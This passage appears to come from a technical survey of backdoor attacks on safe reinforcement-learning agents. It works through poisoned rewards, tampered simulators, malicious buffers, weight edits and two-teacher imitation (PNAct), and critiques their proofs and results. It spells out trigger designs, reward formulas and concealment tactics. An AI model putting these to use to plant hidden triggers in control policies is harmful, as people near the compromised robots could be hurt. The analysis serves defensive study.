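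With at most 0.5% of training steps poisoned, the attack succeeded every time, compared with 86.7% for weak TrojDRL and 70.6% for a version of BadRL, another attack with a fixed bonus. The poisoned agent's clean return averaged 96.5% of the unpoisoned agent's, but with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The attack also succeeded every time without the future-reward term, so this task does not test that part of the theory.

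Success here means that the agent chooses to accelerate when the researchers add the trigger to every observation of a clean episode. This measure does not include cost. A car that accelerates may enter a hazard or drive past it, and a short burst of acceleration might not break a limit of 25 unsafe steps. The experiment shows that a lidar pattern can control the car, but not whether the car would break a cost limit.

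### Adjusting the bonus during training

Ma and colleagues took a more empirical approach to the size of the bonus. They tried a range of fixed values on 38 backdoors in six simple control tasks and found none that worked throughout. A larger bonus helped the backdoor and hurt the ordinary task. Their attacker, who can alter observations and read and rewrite the learner's stored experience, therefore adjusts the bonus as training proceeds:

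1. Track the agent's performance on its ordinary task and how often it takes the target action when triggered.
2. Wait until the agent has started to learn the ordinary task, because the backdoor is easier to learn and could otherwise dominate.
3. Add the trigger to some stored steps and set the reward to plus or minus the current bonus. In some of them, also replace the recorded action with the target action.
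4. Raise the bonus while the backdoor lags behind schedule. Once the agent has learned it, narrow the range of possible values by repeated halving.

The study covered 11 tasks in three collections of environments, none of them Safety-Gymnasium. For single backdoors, attack success averaged 85.0%, and the agents kept 93.9% of normal performance. The harmonic mean of these two measures, averaged across backdoors, was 0.861. The best of four simpler reward rules scored 0.584, and TrojDRL's rule scored 0.555.

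On simulated robots with continuous actions, the score fell from 0.872 to 0.450 when the attacker could not replace recorded actions. This is consistent with the weak attacker's problem that the agent rarely tries the target action by chance. The attack also altered far more data than TrojDRL did. In one set of tests, it altered one in every 16 to 64 stored steps.

Planting a backdoor in an already trained agent was harder, with success averaging 74.5% on the six simple tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this difficulty to a loss of plasticity, the network's capacity to keep learning. Many modern agents include techniques that counter this loss, but *Angel or Demon* (2026) notes that earlier backdoor studies mostly omitted these techniques. It examines 14,664 combinations of them and attack scenarios.

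### Tampering with the simulator

Many simulators, MuJoCo among them, only receive actions and return states, and the user's own code computes the reward. The supplier of such a simulator cannot read or change rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that this supplier can still plant a backdoor. In their attack, Daze, the simulator adds the trigger to a small share of observations, and what happens next depends on the agent's response:

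- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
- If the agent does anything else, it loses control for several steps while the simulator carries out random actions. The further the agent's choice was from the target, the longer this lasts. The observations carry a distinctive mark in the meantime.

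The agent therefore loses no reward by obeying the trigger, and usually loses some by ignoring it. The main theorems resemble those of *SleeperNets*. Any optimal policy in the tampered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears, and is also optimal in the honest simulator. The proofs assume that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy, and that triggered and marked observations are distinct from normal ones.

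The results below are for PPO agents with continuous actions and a trigger that appears in 1% of steps. The last column gives the share of training steps in which the agent had lost control.

| Task | Success | Clean return | Return without poisoning | Steps without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |
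| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 | 2.3% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 | 1.7% |

On the first three tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag appended to the observation, which is easier than building one from real sensor readings. On four Atari games, with triggers at 0.3% of steps, the attack success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%.

In the same study, reward-based attacks did poorly on the half-cheetah, where an adapted TrojDRL reached only 20.3%. Ma and colleagues, however, measured 95.2% for TrojDRL's reward rule on a half-cheetah. The two studies used different simulators, success criteria and versions of the rule, so a low score for an older attack may partly reflect how the researchers adapted it.

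Rathbun and colleagues transferred the policies for Intersection and Waiter, which use depth-camera images, to real robots. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. They varied its size and position in simulation so that the backdoor would tolerate small differences. In the intersection test, a wheeled robot normally waited for another robot to cross. When the foam came into view, it accelerated and hit the other robot. In the waiter test, the trigger made a robot carrying a ball on a plate spin to the left and drop it. They report videos and recorded velocities from individual runs, but no success rate on hardware.

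The intersection robot's safety requirement was built into its reward, which deducted 100 points for a collision and 5 for each time step within 0.6 metres of the other robot. These penalties did not prevent the backdoor, because the simulator never carried out the target action in response to a trigger. The robot therefore could not learn during training that obeying the trigger leads to a crash.

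### Compromised components and finished networks

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, consider attackers who have no access to the user's training run. Their TrojanentRL attack is built into the rollout buffer, the software component that stores recent experience for the learner. A user who installs a malicious version from a public repository unknowingly poisons the training. The buffer detects a white-pixel trigger and alters observations and rewards. Retraining from scratch does not help if the user keeps the same buffer.

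InfrectroRL, from the same study, requires only the trained network. The attacker chooses one neuron in each layer and edits its weights so that the chain of neurons activates the target action when the trigger is present. This takes minutes of computation and no training data. The attacker can then upload the edited network under a name similar to the original's. Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games and report that they rival the best training-time attacks.

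*Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) describes another way to plant a backdoor in agents that train alongside third-party policies. One of those policies is malicious, and it interacts with the victim only through ordinary actions in the environment. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack's peak success rate exceeded 90%, and the victim's return fell by 80%.

### Which results extend to a cost limit

The agents in *TrojDRL*, *SleeperNets*, *UNIDOOR*, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* learned from reward alone, so any conclusion from these studies about constrained agents is an inference. Of the five, only *SleeperNets* used a Safety-Gymnasium task.

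The inference is weakest for reward poisoning, because an attacker who changes only the reward leaves the Lagrangian penalty in place. In the yard, the short route has a cost 35 higher than the detour, which is a penalty of 3 at the balancing multiplier of $3/35$. Suppose the attacker replaces the reward in triggered episodes with $b$ for the short route and $-b$ for the detour. The robot takes the short route only if $2b > 3$, so TrojDRL's bonus of 1 is too small, but a bonus of 2 is enough. The theoretical *SleeperNets* reward, 1 for the target action and 0 otherwise, also fails, because it cancels future reward but not cost.

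An attacker who can write any reward can raise the bonus. The multiplier would hardly change, because rare triggered episodes have little effect on the average cost. The attacker might also gain access to the penalised reward that RCPO gives its single critic. The *SleeperNets* theorems would then apply to $r - \lambda c$ if the multiplier is fixed, but they do not cover a multiplier that changes during training.

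Daze would probably carry over to constrained agents more easily. The simulator never executes the target action at a triggered step, so a cost critic would get no more evidence of danger than a reward critic. With a fixed multiplier, the theorems hold if random actions are never optimal for the penalised reward. Loss of control might also send the robot into hazards, which would give a constrained agent another incentive to take the target action when triggered. None of these studies tested this with a multiplier that changes during training.

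An attacker who edits the weights of a trained network does not have to overcome a cost penalty, because the cost limit shapes the weights during training but nothing in the network enforces it afterwards. The InfrectroRL experiments used game images and discrete actions, so it is still uncertain whether the edit works on a Safety-Gymnasium policy, which takes lidar and body-sensor readings as input and outputs continuous motor commands.

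## Reward poisoning against agents trained from logical safety rules

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues attacked safe agents that learn from a rule in signal temporal logic instead of a cost limit. A program scores the agent's behaviour against the rule at every step, and the agent learns to maximise the total of these rewards. The agent learns the safety requirement only through the reward, so an attacker who can alter the reward can change what the agent is trained to treat as safe.

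### From a rule to a reward

Signal temporal logic builds rules from simple comparisons, such as "the distance is less than $r$". It joins them with "not", "and" and operators over time. $F\varphi$ ("finally") is true if $\varphi$ holds at one step or more, and $G\varphi$ ("always") is true if $\varphi$ holds at every step. For the Point robot's Goal task, the rule to reach the goal eventually and always avoid the hazards becomes

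$$\varphi = F(d_g < r_g) \,\wedge\, G(d_c > r_c),$$

where $d_g$ is the distance to the goal, $d_c$ is the distance to the closest hazard, and $r_g$ and $r_c$ are the radii of the goal and the hazards.

A plain true or false gives a learner little guidance, so the program computes the robustness value $\rho$ instead. A comparison becomes a margin, such as $r_g - d_g$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, $F$ takes the largest value over time and $G$ the smallest. Up to step $t$, the Goal rule therefore has the value

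$$\rho_t = \min\Big(\max_{t' \leq t}\big(r_g - d_g(t')\big),\; \min_{t' \leq t}\big(d_c(t') - r_c\big)\Big).$$

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) used this value as the reward at every step. The made-up run below shows how the reward behaves. Distances are measured from the edges of the goal and the hazard, and are negative when the robot is inside.

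| Moment | Distance to goal | Distance to hazard | Goal part so far | Safety part so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Passing near a hazard | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Clipping the hazard | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Reaching the goal | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The reward is negative until the robot reaches the goal, which encourages it to hurry. The reward equals the smaller of a goal term and a safety term, so touching the hazard does not lower it while the goal term is still smaller. The violation affects the reward only at the end, when the reward stays at −0.1 instead of rising to 0.1.

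Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. Changing one part of an "and" does not affect the overall value unless that part is the smallest. They replace the minimum with a weighted average that gives the smallest part the most weight. This average is still sound, meaning it is at least zero exactly when the trajectory satisfies the rule.

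Jiang and colleagues trained their 2024 agents with this smoother version. A parameter $\nu$, whose value they do not report, controls how closely the smoother version follows the minimum. With $\nu = 1$, an unsatisfied rule with two parts always scores between 83% and 100% of the plain minimum, so the minimum is good enough for rough calculations.

### Triggers and attackers

An active trigger is an observation that does not occur in normal operation. In the experiments, the attacker sets the acceleration reading to 5. Jiang, Liu and Kong report in *Demo* that the robot observes 44 numbers on the Goal task, 32 of which are lidar readings for the hazards and the goal. The attacker falsifies one of the few numbers that the robot hardly needs for navigation. Jiang and colleagues give the similar example of vertical acceleration in a self-driving car, which mostly registers gravity and which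 a monitoring system might ignore. To set off the backdoor after deployment, the attacker has to falsify the sensor reading again.

A passive trigger is a situation that occurs without the attacker causing it, in this case the robot coming within 0.3 distance units of an unsafe region. The attacker therefore needs no access after training. The robot is already close to the hazard when the backdoor activates, which leaves little time to intervene.

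As in TrojDRL, a strong attacker, unlike a weak one, can also replace the agent's actions during training. The table lists the signals that each attack changes.

| Trigger | Strong attacker | Weak attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Observation, action, reward | Observation, reward |
| Passive | Action, reward | Reward |

Both attackers know the rule and can read all the sensor data, but do not know the learning algorithm or the network's parameters. The strong attacker must also know which action leads into the hazard. Jiang and colleagues concede that the best such action is hard to find in a real system, even with a second agent trained to look for it. They suggest that an attacker could get the necessary access by uploading a tampered simulator for others to use. The simulator would have to supply the rewards as well as the observations, since all four attacks change the reward.

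### Three changes to the reward

The attacker leaves the reward alone while the robot is outside the trigger region and makes three changes around it:

1. When the robot enters the region, subtract a constant $r_p$ from its reward.
2. While it stays there, replace the reward with the robustness value of the reversed rule $\varphi' = G\neg\varphi_g \wedge F\neg\varphi_s$, where $\varphi_g$ is the goal and $\varphi_s$ the safety condition. This rule demands that the robot never reach the goal and eventually break the safety condition.
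3. When the robot breaks the safety condition, set the reward to $+r_p$.

The second and third changes make the attack effective. Before contact, the value of the reversed rule depends on how close the robot has come to the hazard so far. In a region 0.3 units wide, this value lies between about −0.3 and 0 and rises as the robot gets closer, which guides the learner towards the hazard. The bonus for contact is far larger. With $r_p = 50$ and a discount factor of 0.99, contact ten steps away is worth $50 \cdot 0.99^{10} \approx 45$. If the robot turns back, it receives only the ordinary reward, which is negative until it reaches the goal.

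The first change is for concealment. Without the penalty, a hazard 100 steps away would still be worth about 18, and the robot might head for it from across the arena. With the penalty, a robot that enters the region and hits the hazard $n$ steps later receives

$$-r_p + \gamma^n r_p = -r_p\,(1 - \gamma^n)$$

from the two constants together. This is always negative, so the bonus alone never makes it worthwhile to enter from outside. Once inside, the robot has already paid the penalty and only the bonus lies ahead. The intended result is a policy that keeps its distance from hazards but drives into one when it comes near.

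When the trigger is active, "entering" means the first falsified reading, so the second change needs falsified readings at two consecutive steps. If the attacker chose 2% of steps independently, only one in fifty triggered steps would be followed by another. The attacker presumably keeps the trigger on for several steps, but Jiang and colleagues do not give a duration. They suggest applying it during training near unsafe regions, where a violation is more likely.

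### How large the penalty must be

Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound on $r_p$. Let $Q(\tilde{x}, a)$ be the discounted total of ordinary rewards that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in the triggered state $\tilde{x}$. Let $a$ be the normal action and $a'$ the one that leads into the hazard. The attacker wants the penalty to outweigh the advantage of the normal action:

$$Q(\tilde{x}, a) - r_p < Q(\tilde{x}, a'), \quad\text{that is,}\quad r_p > Q(\tilde{x}, a) - Q(\tilde{x}, a').$$

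The proof replaces the right-hand side with the largest value it could have. It takes $Q(\tilde{x}, a)$ to be at most zero, because every reward is negative as long as the robot has not reached the goal. For $Q(\tilde{x}, a')$, it assumes the worst possible reward at every step. With $\Theta < 0$ as the lowest robustness value in any trigger state, this gives

$$Q(\tilde{x}, a') \geq \Theta + \gamma\Theta + \gamma^2\Theta + \dots$$

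Jiang and colleagues replace the sum with $\gamma\Theta/(1-\gamma)$ and conclude that

$$r_p > \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,|\Theta|,$$

which is $99|\Theta|$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. But a series that starts with $\Theta$ itself adds up to $\Theta/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound should be $100|\Theta|$. The published figure is correct only if no more than 458 steps remain in the episode. This error of 1% makes little practical difference. A more serious gap is that the robot may go on to reach the goal after the normal action, and its later rewards are then positive. The proof leaves out this case, so $Q(\tilde{x}, a)$ can exceed zero unless the episode ends at the goal.

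All the experiments use $r_p = 50$, which meets the bound only if $|\Theta|$ is about 0.5 or less. Jiang and colleagues describe 50 as sufficiently large for these tasks and note that an attacker could estimate $\Theta$ by monitoring training, but they never report its value. On the Goal task, $|\Theta| \leq 0.5$ would mean, under the plain minimum, that the robot never approaches a hazard before it has been within 0.5 units of the goal. This seems unlikely in an arena with three hazards. The axis in their plots of the goal part for this task extends to −1.6. The plots cover only steps outside the trigger region, so they do not give $\Theta$, but if the robot met a hazard when the goal part was −1.6, the bound would require a penalty of about 160. Setting $r_p = 50$ therefore probably did not satisfy the bound on this task.

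The attack worked anyway, which is not surprising because the bound is a worst case and leaves out the bonus and the reversed rule, both of which also push the robot towards the hazard.

Meeting the bound also does not ensure concealment. Suppose a robot just outside the trigger region would earn −0.5 a step for 50 steps and then reach the goal, for a discounted total of about −19.8. If it enters the region and hits the hazard ten steps later, the penalty and the bonus add up to −4.8, and the reversed rule contributes −2.9 at worst, for a total of −7.7. The learner therefore does better by seeking out the hazard, even though $r_p = 50$ satisfies the published bound for $|\Theta| = 0.5$. The penalty keeps the robot away only if contact would take more than about 28 steps. Like the proof, this calculation ignores any reward after the violation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the condition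 in their proof, which establishes concealment only for a "sufficiently large" number of steps between entry and violation, and a trigger region 0.3 units wide may not provide that many.

### Violation rates

Jiang and colleagues trained PPO policies for ten million steps on the Point robot's Goal, Circle, Push and Button tasks and poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the steps (50,000 to 200,000). They measured the violation rate over 1,000 test episodes per task.

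For comparison, they ran strong and weak versions of TrojDRL with the same acceleration trigger. The weak version normally rewards one of a few discrete actions. For continuous motor commands, they changed its reward to $1 - \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert$, which increases as the agent's action approaches the malicious one.

The table gives the violation rates at 2% poisoning. Rates without the trigger are in brackets.

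| Attack | Goal | Circle | Push | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong passive | 51.4% | 36.8% | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| Weak passive | 41.2% | 28.8% | 83.2% | 89.2% |
| Strong active | 60.0% (13.0%) | 49.6% (10.6%) | 97.8% (26.8%) | 90.2% (30.0%) |
| Weak active | 50.6% (11.3%) | 40.8% (12.2%) | 48.4% (24.2%) | 77.2% (20.1%) |
| Strong TrojDRL | 35.6% (16.6%) | 9.6% (9.2%) | 92.1% (84.4%) | 57.2% (33.8%) |
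| Weak TrojDRL | 33.0% (21.8%) | 10.8% (9.0%) | 47.4% (27.8%) | 46.8% (26.0%) |

The trigger has the clearest effect under the strong active attack, where it raises the violation rate by 39 percentage points on Circle and 71 on Push. Control over actions matters most on Push, where the weak active attack produces only half the strong attack's violation rate.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the high rates on Push and Button to the robot having to first find a box or choose among several buttons, which gives it more opportunities to touch something unsafe. On Push, the strong passive attack reached a rate of 85.6% even at 0.5% poisoning. On Goal, its rate rose from 28.9% at 0.5% to 54.2% at 1.5%, then levelled off.

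On Push, the strong version of TrojDRL mostly produced a robot that was unsafe with or without the trigger. Its policy violated the rule in 92.1% of episodes with the trigger, far more than either weak attack achieved, but also in 84.4% of episodes without it. On Circle, the trigger made almost no difference to either version of TrojDRL.

Jiang and colleagues' four attacks do not always outperform the baselines, although their paper states that all four do. With 0.5% poisoning on Goal, the weak TrojDRL baseline caused violations in 14.1% of episodes, compared with 12.1% for the strong active attack and 8.4% for the weak active attack.

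The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the three-part reward. TrojDRL's rewards never exceed 1 here, while the new attacks use 50, so some of the difference may come from the size of the rewards. Jiang and colleagues did not scale the TrojDRL rule up to 50 or remove one of the three changes, and either test would separate the two explanations. The reversed rule adapts to the state, but $r_p$ is a fixed constant, the kind of reward change that Rathbun and colleagues found unreliable.

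The attacks were less effective against TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that learn from stored experience. Jiang and colleagues tested both algorithms over 500 episodes but do not state the poisoning rate.

| Algorithm and attack | Goal | Circle | Push | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, strong passive | 26.8% | 13.6% | 76.2% | 67.0% |
| TD3, strong active | 17.4% | 16.6% | 65.8% | 48.2% |
| SAC, strong passive | 19.4% | 9.8% | 54.8% | 42.6% |
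| SAC, strong active | 18.2% | 7.2% | 45.0% | 33.4% |

They conclude that the attacks also work on such algorithms. That is plausible for Push, but the lower figures are hard to interpret without rates for untriggered or untampered policies. On Circle, no attack on SAC exceeded 9.8%, less than the poisoned PPO policies reached without a trigger. Larger networks gave little protection. When the networks had four or six layers instead of three, the strong passive attack on PPO still caused violations in 82% to 87% of Push episodes and about 92% of Button episodes.

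### Concealment

The 2024 study does not report how often an untampered agent broke the safety rule, but the later paper by Jiang and colleagues on attacks after deployment provides a partial reference. They trained an untampered PPO policy for the same number of steps on a Goal task that also had three hazards. It reached the goal in more than 95% of episodes and broke the safety rule in fewer than 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the later agent learned from the plain minimum and the two studies may have used different episode lengths.

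By this standard, the active backdoor is not well hidden. The strong version's violation rate without the trigger is 13.0%, more than six times the reference, so a tester would expect about 13 violations in 100 ordinary episodes instead of at most two. The weak version, at 11.3%, is hidden only slightly better. A tester with no unpoisoned policy for comparison might still accept either rate as normal for the task.

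Jiang and colleagues report that the TrojDRL baselines are less stealthy. This is true at 2% poisoning on Goal, Push and Button, but at 0.5% the baselines are mostly stealthier than the new attacks. On Goal, for example, the TrojDRL policies broke the rule in 4.6% and 5.7% of untriggered episodes at 0.5% poisoning, compared with 9.0% and 10.1% for the new active attacks. The low TrojDRL rates also suggest that an unpoisoned policy in this experiment would have broken the rule in around 5% of episodes or fewer. If so, the new attacks noticeably damaged normal behaviour even at the lowest poisoning rate.

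The passive backdoor has a more basic problem because its trigger occurs in ordinary driving. A tester would therefore see the 51.4% violation rate on Goal with no attacker present. Such a policy has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing ten test episodes without a violation.

Jiang and colleagues plot the goal part of the rule over 100 steps while the robot is outside the trigger region, as evidence that the backdoor is concealed. The poisoned policy stays close to the untampered one, so the robot still makes normal progress towards its goal. But these plots do not measure safety, and they exclude the steps at which the robot misbehaves. This kind of passive backdoor would stay hidden only if the robot rarely came near a hazard during testing, for example because the user tested it in an emptier arena than the one where it would work.

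### Agents with a separate cost

The formal model in the 2024 study includes a cost function, but the training objective never uses it, so the agent maximises only its reward. The safety rule is part of that reward, as the collision penalty was for the robot in the previous section's simulator attack. The experiments show that poisoned rewards can override a safety rule that exists only in the reward. They do not test whether the same poison would make a Lagrangian agent exceed a cost limit.

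There is reason to expect agents trained from logical rules to respond differently to reward poisoning than Lagrangian agents. The logical rule limits the penalty for violations, because the safety part can never fall below $-r_c$, the value at the centre of a hazard, however often the robot goes there. A Lagrangian agent's multiplier has no upper limit unless the trainer sets one. If a triggered run through a hazard has a cost of 40, for example, the penalty outweighs a bonus of 50 once the multiplier exceeds 1.25, ignoring discounting.

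An active trigger present in 2% of steps would probably barely change such an agent's multiplier, as with the rare triggers in the yard. A passive backdoor that fired in half of all episodes would probably raise the average cost during training, and the multiplier would keep rising while that average exceeded the limit. An attacker could avoid this by falsifying the cost as well, but that would be a different attack that requires greater access.

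Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents trained from logical rules and agents trained with a separate cost share the same weaknesses because both balance the goal against safety. Their evidence comes from attacks that distort the observations of a finished policy. In the strongest attack, the attacker knows both the policy and the system. It caused violations in 74.6% of Goal episodes for the rule-trained agent, and in 67.4% to 80.4% for four algorithms with a separate cost, including PPO-Lagrangian.

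The agents' results were less similar under weaker attacks. An attacker who knew neither the policy nor the system achieved 38.6% against the rule-trained agent but at most 27.4% against the other four. Attacks that only tried to lower the reward achieved less against the rule-trained agent (6.8% to 11.4%) than against the others (12.4% to 19.0%). All of these policies were trained without tampering, so the comparison does not test whether the multiplier can counteract poisoned rewards during training.

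## Backdoors learned from a safe and an unsafe policy

An attacker who runs the whole training process can directly choose which actions the network learns, without corrupting any rewards. Guo and colleagues' PNAct uses this control to plant a backdoor in agents that have a cost separate from the reward and a limit on that cost. The method is named after its positive and negative action samples, which the network learns to copy and avoid, respectively. After delivering the policy to a client, the attacker can activate the backdoor by rearranging some objects around the robot.

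### The backdoored constrained decision process

Guo and colleagues start from the constrained Markov decision process and divide its states into normal states $\mathcal{X}$ and backdoor states $\mathring{\mathcal{X}}$, which contain the trigger. No state belongs to both sets. They assume that the trigger is redundant information, so adding it to a normal state $x$ to make a backdoor state $\mathring{x}$ does not change where an action leads:

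$$P(s' \mid \mathring{x}, a) = P(s' \mid x, a).$$

The backdoored policy $\mathring{\pi}$ combines two others. The optimal safe policy $\pi_s^*$ earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, and the optimal unsafe policy $\pi_u^*$ earns the most reward among policies that exceed it. The attacker wants

$$\mathring{\pi}(\cdot \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_s^*(\cdot \mid s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{X}, \\ \pi_u^*(\cdot \mid s) & \text{if } s \in \mathring{\mathcal{X}}. \end{cases}$$

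The second property is that the expected cost of an episode must exceed $\kappa$ if the episode is triggered and stay within $\kappa$ if it is clean, with as much reward as possible in both cases. The first property does not guarantee this, because an episode is defined as triggered if it contains even one backdoor state, and one unsafe action in an otherwise careful episode would rarely push the cost over 25. The experiments avoid this problem by keeping the trigger in place for the entire episode.

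The assumption that the trigger changes nothing else suits a patch of pixels better than the cross of five vases used in the experiments. Guo and colleagues describe the vases as obstacles to the robot's view and movement, and Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* documentation page lists them as movable. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the easier version of the task has one vase, which never adds cost, and the harder version has ten, which do. The PNAct arena, with eight hazards and five vases, matches neither, and the main paper does not specify whether its vases add cost. Rearranging them might therefore also change the cost for a robot without a backdoor.

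### Training a student from two teachers

Nobody knows the two optimal policies, so the attacker trains substitutes. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, supplies the unsafe teacher. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian or RCPO supplies the safe one. A third policy, the student, then learns from both:

1. Run several normal episodes with randomly placed vases, then one episode with the vases in the trigger arrangement.
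2. At each step, let the student act, and sample the action that each teacher would have taken in the same state.
3. In a normal state, record the safe teacher's action as the positive action $a^+$ and the unsafe teacher's action as the negative action $a^-$. In a backdoor state, swap the two.
4. Update the student so that its action moves towards $a^+$ and away from $a^-$.
5. Update a reward critic and a cost critic from the rewards and costs that the student received.

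Because the student controls the robot, the teachers give advice on the situations the student gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.

For continuous actions, the action loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \lambda\, J\big(\mathring{\pi}(s), a^+\big) - (1-\lambda)\, J\big(\mathring{\pi}(s), a^-\big),$$

where $J$ measures the difference between two actions, for example by their squared error. In this section $\lambda$ is the weight on the positive action, not the Lagrange multiplier. The critics have the losses

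$$\mathcal{L}_d = \Big(V_d(s_t) - \big(d_t + \gamma V_d(s_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2, \qquad d \in \{r, c\},$$

which compare each estimate with the reward or cost just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Training minimises the weighted sum $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_r + \mu\mathcal{L}_c$.

The critics have their own parameters, and the action loss contains no value estimate, cost or limit. With the loss written this way, the critics evaluate the student's behaviour without influencing it, and the cost limit affects the student only through the safe teacher. Guo and colleagues include the critics to give the model a normal actor-critic structure, which makes it less conspicuous.

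PNAct therefore bypasses a Lagrangian learner's penalty, rather than overcoming it, by training the student through imitation. The experiments test how well one network can imitate two policies and switch between them. They do not show whether a multiplier would resist poisoned rewards. The attacker could instead deliver both teachers with a rule for switching between them, which would satisfy the first property exactly. But a client who inspected the software would find that rule, whereas in a single network it is hidden in the weights.

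### Where the action loss has its minimum

Suppose $J$ is the squared error and the action is a single number $a$. The loss is then

$$L(a) = \lambda(a - a^+)^2 - (1-\lambda)(a - a^-)^2.$$

Setting its derivative, $2\lambda(a-a^+) - 2(1-\lambda)(a-a^-)$, to zero gives

$$a^* = \frac{\lambda a^+ - (1-\lambda)a^-}{2\lambda - 1} = a^+ + \frac{1-\lambda}{2\lambda-1}\,(a^+ - a^-).$$

The second derivative is $2(2\lambda - 1)$, so $a^*$ is a minimum only if $\lambda$ is greater than $1/2$. The second form of the equation shows that this minimum lies beyond the positive action, on the side away from the negative one. With $a^+ = 1$, $a^- = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the minimum is at 1.33, so the student overshoots the positive action by a third of the distance between the two teachers' actions. The overshoot is an eighth of that distance at $\lambda = 0.9$ and twice that distance at $\lambda = 0.6$.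 The minimum is at the positive action only when $\lambda = 1$, which removes the negative action from the loss.

The overshoot occurs only where the teachers disagree, for example near a hazard on the way to the goal. The teachers' actions are random samples, but with squared error the location of the minimum depends only on their averages.

At $\lambda = 1/2$ the squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, which has no minimum unless the teachers agree. Below $1/2$ the curve bends downwards, and the student can reduce the loss without limit by moving further from the negative action. In practice, a robot's limited range of motion prevents this, but the student can still learn a bad action. In Safety-Gymnasium, for example, the Point robot's commands range from −1 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a positive action of 1 and a negative action of 0.8, the lowest loss in that range is at −1,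 which is opposite in sign to both teachers' actions.

The range also limits the overshoot when $\lambda$ is above $1/2$. The Point robot cannot execute a command of 1.33, so at full power it would act just as the positive teacher does. The overshoot affects its behaviour only when the positive action is inside the range.

For discrete actions, Guo and colleagues suggest cross-entropy, which makes the loss $-\lambda\log p^+ + (1-\lambda)\log p^-$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the student's probabilities for the positive and negative actions. If the two actions differ, this loss has no minimum for any $\lambda$ below 1, because it falls without limit as $p^-$ approaches zero. An implementation would need to cap the negative term or stop training early. All the robots in the experiments have continuous actions, so this problem does not affect the results.

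The main paper does not report the value of $\lambda$. The students did learn to complete the task, which suggests a value above $1/2$.

### Results in 45 settings

Guo and colleagues trained students for the Point, Car and Ant robots on the Goal task, with three safe teachers for each robot. They also varied $n$, the interval between triggered episodes, from 5 to 25 in steps of 5, so the trigger appeared in about 20% of training episodes at $n = 5$ and about 4% at $n = 25$. These shares are much higher than in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, which used at most 2%, but an attacker who runs the training has little reason to keep the share low. Guo and colleagues tested each of the 45 settings over 100 episodes per condition, with $\kappa = 25$.

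The Point robot with a TRPO-Lagrangian teacher and $n = 5$ is one of the clearest successes. The student's mean cost was 22.9 in clean episodes and 55.2 in triggered ones, and its reward rose from 21.0 to 24.3. In the same vase arrangement, the unsafe teacher had a cost of 52.7 and a reward of 24.8, so the student had learned to copy it closely.

According to the results table, 40 of the 45 students passed both the effectiveness test and the stealthiness test. All 15 Car students passed, as did 13 of the Point students and 12 of the Ant students. Three Ant students stayed within the cost limit despite the trigger. One Point student exceeded the limit in clean episodes, with a cost of 25.59, and another failed both tests.

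Four of the five failures occurred at $n = 25$. The triggered cost, averaged over all robots and teachers, fell from 42.1 at $n = 5$ to 33.5 at $n = 25$. Guo and colleagues explain that with fewer triggered episodes, the safe teacher's examples dominate and the student becomes more cautious. They extended the interval to 100 for the Ant robot and found the same tendency.

Some of the 40 passes are marginal. The Ant student with a PPO-Lagrangian teacher at $n = 20$ had a triggered cost of 25.25, 0.25 over the limit, with a reported spread of 30.62. If the spreads are standard deviations, the triggered cost exceeded the limit by more than two standard errors in 26 of the 40 passes, and the other 14 could plausibly be due to chance. If the spreads are variances, as the paper calls them, only three passes remain doubtful. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much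 the results would change with a different random seed.

In a larger test of one setting, Guo and colleagues ran the Point student with an RCPO teacher and $n = 10$ for 1,000 episodes. Most clean episodes had costs below the limit, and most triggered episodes had costs above it. The difference in average cost was therefore not caused only by a few extreme episodes.

The choice of safe teacher also affected behaviour in triggered episodes, where the student was supposed to copy the unsafe teacher. In these episodes, Point students with a TRPO-Lagrangian safe teacher earned rewards of 22.1 to 24.3, close to the unsafe teacher's 24.8, while those with a PPO-Lagrangian safe teacher earned only 6.9 to 11.3. One possible explanation is that the target of the action loss depends on both teachers, because the loss pushes the student away from the safe teacher's action when the trigger is present.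 Another is that the student had mostly seen examples from a safe teacher that did the task badly, and never fully learned to switch to copying the unsafe one.

### Whether the vases alone raise the cost

Guo and colleagues also ran the teachers with the vases in both arrangements. The table compares mean costs, averaged over the three algorithms for the safe teachers and over all 15 settings per robot for the students.

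| Robot | Safe teachers, random vases | Safe teachers, trigger | Students, random vases | Students, trigger | Unsafe teacher, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 24.9 | 24.4 | 20.5 | 39.7 | 55.4 |
| Point | 24.0 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 52.7 |
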